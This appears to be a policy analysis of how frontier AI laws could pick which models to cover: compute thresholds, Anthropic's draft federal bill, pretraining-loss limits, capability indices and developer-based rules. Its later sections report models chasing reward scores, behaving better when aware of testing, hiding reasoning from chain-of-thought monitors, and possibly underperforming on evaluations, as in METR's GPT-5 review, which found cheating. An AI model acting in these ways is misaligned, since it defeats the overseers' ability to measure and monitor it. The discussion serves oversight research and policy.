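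The disclosure weakens the case for using 10²⁶ as the only test, since most of the 2026 models from Anthropic, a leading developer, didn't reach it. California, New York and Illinois all use that threshold. Their company-wide duties would still apply to Anthropic if its largest models exceed the threshold and it meets the states' other conditions. But duties tied to individual frontier models would not cover most of its releases. The EU's lower threshold should cover more of them.

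IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that McCandlish similarly concluded that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs could exclude quite capable models. According to McCandlish, relying on it alone had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, outside regulation. McCandlish still considers compute an important input to AI research, but wants policymakers to also look at what models can do and how fast AI is speeding up research. If AI systems do more of the work of improving algorithms, capabilities could rise faster without larger training runs.

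A fixed threshold can also stop covering a particular level of capability within a year. In the same forum thread, Vladimir Nesov guesses that Claude Fable 5 took about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train and that methods developed since then are about three times as efficient. If he is right, a new model of the same ability would need only about 10²⁶ FLOP, which is right at the American threshold. Nesov inferred these numbers from prices and published loss curves, so they could easily be wrong.

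backslashN worries about a wider consequence. Proposals for international limits on AI often depend on monitoring large clusters of chips, because other countries could detect them. If a frontier model needs less compute than outsiders believed, a government or company could train one in secret on fewer chips. At peak speed, 5,300 A100 chips could perform 10²⁵ operations in ten weeks, while 10²⁶ would take ten times as many chips. External checking, one of the main advantages that Heim and Koessler claim for compute, works best when dangerous models require conspicuous amounts of it.

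### The proposed federal threshold of 10²⁵

Anthropic described a threshold of 10²⁶ as a starting point when it supported California's law. In June 2026 it began recommending 10²⁵ for large developers. Its proposed Advanced AI Framework would cover a company only if it passes that threshold and either has more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development, according to 虎嗅网's *Anthropic被曝向美国国会议员递交前沿AI安全法案草案* (2026).

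The proposal became controversial on 16 October, when Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, said the draft translated the framework into legislative language (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

McCandlish defends the lower threshold by arguing that if powerful models now need less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, a law meant to cover them needs a lower threshold. McCandlish also expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals and so has more models between the two thresholds. This comparison is a guess, since Anthropic doesn't know its rivals' figures.

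David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected the day after the leak. In a post quoted by 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he wrote that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies", but that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for federal safety legislation, Sacks argued that the rules would burden developers of much less capable systems. He argued that the law would also give established companies an advantage over small firms and independent developers, because they could absorb the costs more easily.

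Part of this objection depends on how much compute frontier models use. The EconoTimes report puts leading models at about 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold of 10²⁵. Four days after Sacks's remarks, Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models had used 10²⁶ FLOP or less. The largest models from Anthropic and other developers may well use more, but the threshold is much closer to the frontier than the report's estimate suggests.

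The revenue and spending tests address Sacks's concern about small firms for now. 虎嗅网 counts only five companies that meet the framework's conditions: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. But Sacks said "eventually", and his objection is stronger in the long run. If Kumar and Manning are roughly right, more than a hundred models will have crossed 10²⁵ by the end of 2028. The compute test would then exclude fewer and fewer companies, and the law's reach would depend mostly on fixed dollar amounts in a fast-growing industry. 虎嗅网 points out that a company that exceeded those amounts would have to pay for a safety team, outside evaluations and a reporting system all at once. Raising the dollar amounts would protect growing companies better than returning to 10²⁶, which would also exempt capable models built by the richest developers.

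Safety advocates attacked the same draft as too weak, mainly because of how it would treat models the law covered. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the government could block a model only by persuading a federal court that it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk. The harm would have to exceed $1 billion in damage or involve the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, and it would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators would check the models, but the draft set no licensing standards for the evaluators. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, considers the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July.

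This criticism also matters for Heim and Koessler's argument, because they accept an imprecise threshold on the grounds that closer scrutiny is supposed to follow. If the evaluators are lax or the government can't act on what they find, a better compute threshold won't make up for it. Anthropic has promised to revise the part of the draft that overrides state laws, and Cimino said it was probably time to re-evaluate the harm thresholds too.

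The lower compute threshold would also go out of date. Moving from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ makes up for about 15 months of progress if efficiency improves sixfold each year, or about 25 months if it improves threefold. Congress can take several years to act, as Amodei notes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), so a threshold that is right when someone drafts a bill may be too high when the law takes effect.

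## Measures proposed in place of size and compute

Parameter count and training compute both describe what a developer puts into a model. In late 2026 the chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic argued publicly about limiting pretraining loss, which is a result of training. Other proposals rely on test results or the size of the company. A workable measure should let developers know before training whether a model will cross the threshold, and outsiders should be able to check the number. It should also mean the same thing at different companies and remain useful when companies try to avoid crossing the threshold.

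### Pretraining loss as a limit

Scaling laws use parameters, text and compute to predict loss, so one could limit the loss directly. Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argued for this in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, on the grounds that a model gets most of its intelligence from learning to predict a very large body of data, and that other techniques mainly make use of that intelligence. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 0.69 gives a perplexity of 2, which means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

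OpenAI's latest released model, GPT-6.2 Astra, has a loss of 0.761, and a model that OpenAI had not released by November has a loss of 0.732, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss between about 0.70 and 0.68, but does not know what they will be. Under the proposal, developers would agree not to cross a common limit, based on loss and other measurements, until they can understand and monitor their models better. One possible milestone is a successor to current chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

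A limit on loss can take effect early. A developer can forecast loss from smaller runs, monitor it during the main run and stop at the limit, all before reinforcement learning begins. The capabilities that come with a given loss are much harder to forecast than the loss itself.

The pretraining loss of OpenAI's models recently began to fall much faster. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, analysed the figures for 13 models that OpenAI has trained since GPT-3.5. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) describes a fit with two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before that date and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. At the new rate, the loss of OpenAI's released models would fall from 0.761 to 0.70 in about five months, compared with almost three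 years at the old rate.

The steeper line covers less than a year of releases, and all the losses come from one small test set taken from OpenAI's own code. Staff quoted in *GPT 4.5* call this code their best test data, because they know it isn't public and models haven't trained on it. But outsiders can't repeat the measurement, because the code is secret. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement, though the blog doubts it. Newer models may also have improved more on code than on other text, because developers now train them on more code.

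### Similar losses, different capabilities

Kaplan answered Pachocki in December by publishing the losses of Anthropic's models. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit, the first being that it leaves out reinforcement learning. The table shows 机器之心's figures for both companies. The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's index.

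| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the 22-point gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning. *Don't Worry About the Vase* points out that the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so a limit just below GPT-4's loss would have allowed most of the progress in between.

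*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, by Vladimir Ivanov, estimates how much progress would continue under a limit on loss. Ivanov fitted a formula to 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. It predicts their scores on Epoch AI's index from the loss of the underlying pretrained model and the release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models as a group gained 13.3 points a year, so about 52% of the progress would have continued under such a limit, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%.

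If the same holds for closed models, a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. This is doubtful, because companies facing such a limit would put more effort into reinforcement learning than the developers in Ivanov's sample did, so the share of progress that continued could be higher. Ivanov also got nearly the same result with losses measured on web text, code or miscellaneous data, which makes OpenAI's use of code seem a less serious flaw.

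### The tokenizer problem

The table also shows that the two companies' losses are not comparable. Claude Fable 5.2 has a loss of 0.237, less than a third of GPT-6.2 Astra's, although Anthropic's index puts the two only three points apart. Even Claude 1, from March 2023, had a loss of 0.313. If a limit of 0.70 were applied to Anthropic's figures, every Claude model released would cross it.

In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, David Manheim (2026) had already identified one cause of the mismatch. Companies report loss per token, but their tokenizers divide text into tokens of different sizes. Anthropic's tokenizer produces many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Smaller tokens are easier to predict because the start of a word often reveals the rest.

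Suppose two models read the same 1,000-character passage. One company's tokenizer divides it into 250 tokens, and its model has an average loss of 1.0 nat on each. (A nat is the unit of loss when one uses natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.) The other company's tokenizer produces 325 tokens, and its model averages 0.77 nats:

250 × 1.0 = 250 nats

325 × 0.77 = 250 nats

Both models encode the passage in the same amount of information, so they predict it equally well. But a limit of 0.8 nats per token would stop only the second company. Dividing by the number of characters instead gives both models the same loss, 0.25 nats per character.

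Several OpenAI employees replied to Manheim that such an adjustment was easy and that they hadn't made a specific proposal. Manheim complains that a company proposing a common rule in good faith shouldn't leave its rivals to explain why the rule needs correcting. OpenAI's own curve may have the same fault. The company changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and *Don't Worry About the Vase* notes a concern that the published losses don't account for the change.

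Even after converting the units, someone has to choose the text on which the models are tested. Ivanov could compare models from different developers because their weights were public, and tested them on text newer than their training data. For closed models, an outside body would have to collect new text, keep it secret and get access to pretrained models that companies never release. Larsen, Lifland and Westover think a reasonable third party could build the shared data set fairly easily (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026). Getting access to the models would probably be harder.

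### Raising the loss on purpose

Kaplan's second objection is that a company could raise its measured loss without making its finished model worse. Loss usually drops as the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, so the company could change that schedule and measure a higher loss. It could also add other training objectives, or test the model on text formatted differently from its training data. In its account, 机器之心 stresses that the company would lose almost nothing by doing this, because customers don't pay for a low pretraining loss.

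Larsen and colleagues give an extreme example. A model could be extremely capable without ever using the letter Z, but if it gives every token containing a Z a probability of zero, its loss is infinite if one appears in the test text. An auditor would notice an infinite loss at once. A milder trick would be to reserve 3% of the model's probability for a token that never occurs, which would raise the loss on every token by 0.030 without changing how the model ranks the other tokens. That increase is slightly more than the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and OpenAI's unreleased model.

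To catch such tricks, Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model briefly to bring out capabilities the company has hidden. They admit that honest cases could be hard to judge too. For instance, a company might have good technical reasons to train a model to predict several tokens at once, which might raise the model's ordinary next-token loss.

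Manheim thinks loss is still harder to manipulate than most plausible alternatives, short of deliberate sabotage. That may be true while companies use loss only for their own research, where a misleading figure would hurt them. Under a binding limit on loss, a company would gain by distorting the figure, so an auditor with access to the pretrained model and its code would be essential.

### What companies would do instead

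Kaplan's third objection is about safety. If developers can't improve pretraining, they may apply far more reinforcement learning to smaller pretrained models, or even move ordinary next-token prediction into the reinforcement-learning stage. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, and a badly designed reward in one of them can teach a model to chase scores instead of doing what its developer intended.

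As evidence, Kaplan compared four Claude models that went through post-training at the same time. An automated audit scored their misbehaviour (lower is better). Haiku 5.5 got 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 got 3.10, Opus 5.5 got 2.79 and Fable 5.2 got 2.67, so the models with stronger pretraining behaved better. Kaplan calls this preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested and may have behaved well for that reason. Four models from one company are also too small a sample to settle the question.

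OpenAI, by contrast, found that as loss falls, models can complete more tasks without writing out their reasoning, and worries that this leaves less for monitors to check. Kaplan accepts this and adds that Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning on request. One reply is that developers can also build stronger monitors from stronger pretrained models, but nobody has shown which effect is larger.

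A limit on loss would also leave developers free to keep discovering better training methods. Larsen and colleagues warn that unused methods would accumulate, and that someone could steal them or a company could use them to catch up very quickly once the limit ended. They think reinforcement learning alone may already be enough to turn existing pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher. They still support the proposal, because any delay would give people more time and extending an existing standard would be easier than creating the first one. They would prefer to combine it with restrictions on developing new pretraining methods.

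### How a capability index works

An index of test results, such as Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, reflects improvements from every stage of training. Few models have been run on all the same tests, so Ho and colleagues' method relies on overlaps between the sets of tests used for different models.

Suppose model A scores 50% on a test and model B scores 73%. With a slope of 1 in Ho and colleagues' formula, B is one unit more capable than A. If B then scores 27% on a harder test that A has never taken, that test is one unit above B and two above A, so the formula predicts that A would score 12% on it. The real calculation fits all the models and tests at once and excludes models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. When models get nearly full marks on an old test, a harder one can extend the scale.

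Pretraining loss and the index have recently shown faster progress at different times, so a regulator who tracked only one would have missed a change that was clear in the other. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four capability measures, including the index, and attributed it to reasoning models. OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed while those models were coming out. When loss began to fall faster in 2026, METR found no matching acceleration in the index, according to 机器之心.

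Companies can compare index scores more easily than losses, but small gaps don't mean much. These are Epoch AI's scores for three models, with their uncertainty ranges:

| Model | Release | Score | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 151.3 to 155.1 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0 to 157.2 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | 156.2 | 153.7 to 159.7 |

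A legal threshold of 155 would fall inside all three ranges. A company whose model scored just above it could reasonably argue that a different selection of tests would have put the model below it.

A single overall score also doesn't show which tasks a model is especially good at. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its overall score predicted, and that Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images as well as text. A model with an ordinary overall score could still be unusually good at planning a cyberattack.

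### Capability tests as legal triggers

Laws could instead base duties on tests for particular dangers, such as whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. The main weakness of these tests is that results arrive only after training, and Heim and Koessler rest their case for compute on this weakness. Before training ends, a developer can only forecast from the general trend, which Ho and colleagues estimate at 0.45 to 0.67 units a year for the best models.

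Kaplan proposes tracking overall capability, the ability to evade monitors, and how much AI speeds up AI research, while keeping loss as an early warning. The proposal also includes a waiting period of some days before a company uses a new frontier model for its own capability research, so that testers can examine it first. A company may already be using a model by the time testers start. In November 2026, Anthropic had an internal model that scored 186.3 on its index, against 179.4 for Fable 5.2, its best released model.

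Test results also depend on how much effort testers put into drawing out a model's abilities. AISI's experiments with larger token limits showed how much one model's measured ability can change, and the choice of tools can matter as much. The comparison between Anthropic and OpenAI in 机器之心's report isn't quite fair, because Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal set-up and OpenAI's in their public one. A law that relied on test scores would have to specify the token budget, the tools and the number of attempts, and update them as methods improved.

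Success on a dangerous task proves that a model can do it, but failure is much weaker evidence that it can't, because better instructions or more attempts might have worked. If a high score brings new duties, a developer that runs its own tests has a reason not to try very hard to get one. Kaplan argues that companies can't easily fake a low score on a general index, since they would have to sell a worse product or lie. This protection is weaker for dangerous abilities, because few customers would notice if a model did badly at designing pathogens.

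Outside testers reduce the problem but still need the company's help. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes its evaluation of GPT-5 before release. METR used an AI system to review the model's reasoning. The review helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, and it revealed many cases of cheating. METR became more confident in the results after OpenAI answered a checklist of questions about the model and the tests. OpenAI and Anthropic have since committed to accepting embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's, who could test models before release.

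A law based on capability would still need a cheaper way to decide which models to test, because testing every new model thoroughly would be expensive and mostly pointless.

### Regulating the developer

Regulators could use a feature of the company as the filter. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for applying the main rules to large developers as organisations, with a trigger such as $1 billion a year in spending on AI research and development. Many of the risks they have in mind depend on how a company behaves, including how well it protects its research and how it uses models internally, rather than on the properties of one finished model.

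Anthropic had three unreleased models between August and November 2026, and a rule that applied only on release would not have covered any of them. A rule that applied to the company could cover them without anyone having to decide which version counted as a new model. Research spending also includes the experiments, generated data and reinforcement learning that the compute figure for a single training run can leave out.

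A company knows its budget in advance, and accountants can check its revenue, but research spending is harder to compare across companies. If one developer buys $3 billion of chips and spreads the cost over five years, it records $600 million a year. Another that rents similar chips for $1.2 billion a year records the full amount each year. A $1 billion threshold on annual research spending would cover only the developer that rents, unless the law set its own accounting rules.

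Revenue is easier to audit but can lag far behind capability. The American state laws use revenue from the previous calendar year. A company that earned $100 million in 2027 and $5 billion in 2028 would avoid the laws' heaviest duties until January 2029, however capable its models became. A well-funded laboratory that sold nothing could avoid them indefinitely. A spending test would cover that laboratory, but might also cover a carmaker that spent $1 billion on self-driving research and never trained a general-purpose model. Pairing the spending test with a modest compute threshold would exclude the carmaker.

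Companies could try to stay below a research spending threshold by splitting up. Counting affiliates together, as the state laws do, prevents the simplest version of this, but separately owned companies could still share methods. A company could also cut its research spending, but that would slow it down, which partly serves the law's purpose.

Better training methods pose a more lasting problem. As they reduce the cost of a given capability, a company far below the $1 billion threshold could match the models that only the largest developers can build today. Lowering the threshold would cover that company but also many harmless ones. A developer threshold also can't cover someone who downloads an open-weight model and cheaply trains away its safeguards, so any duty meant to prevent this has to apply to the original developer before it publishes the weights.
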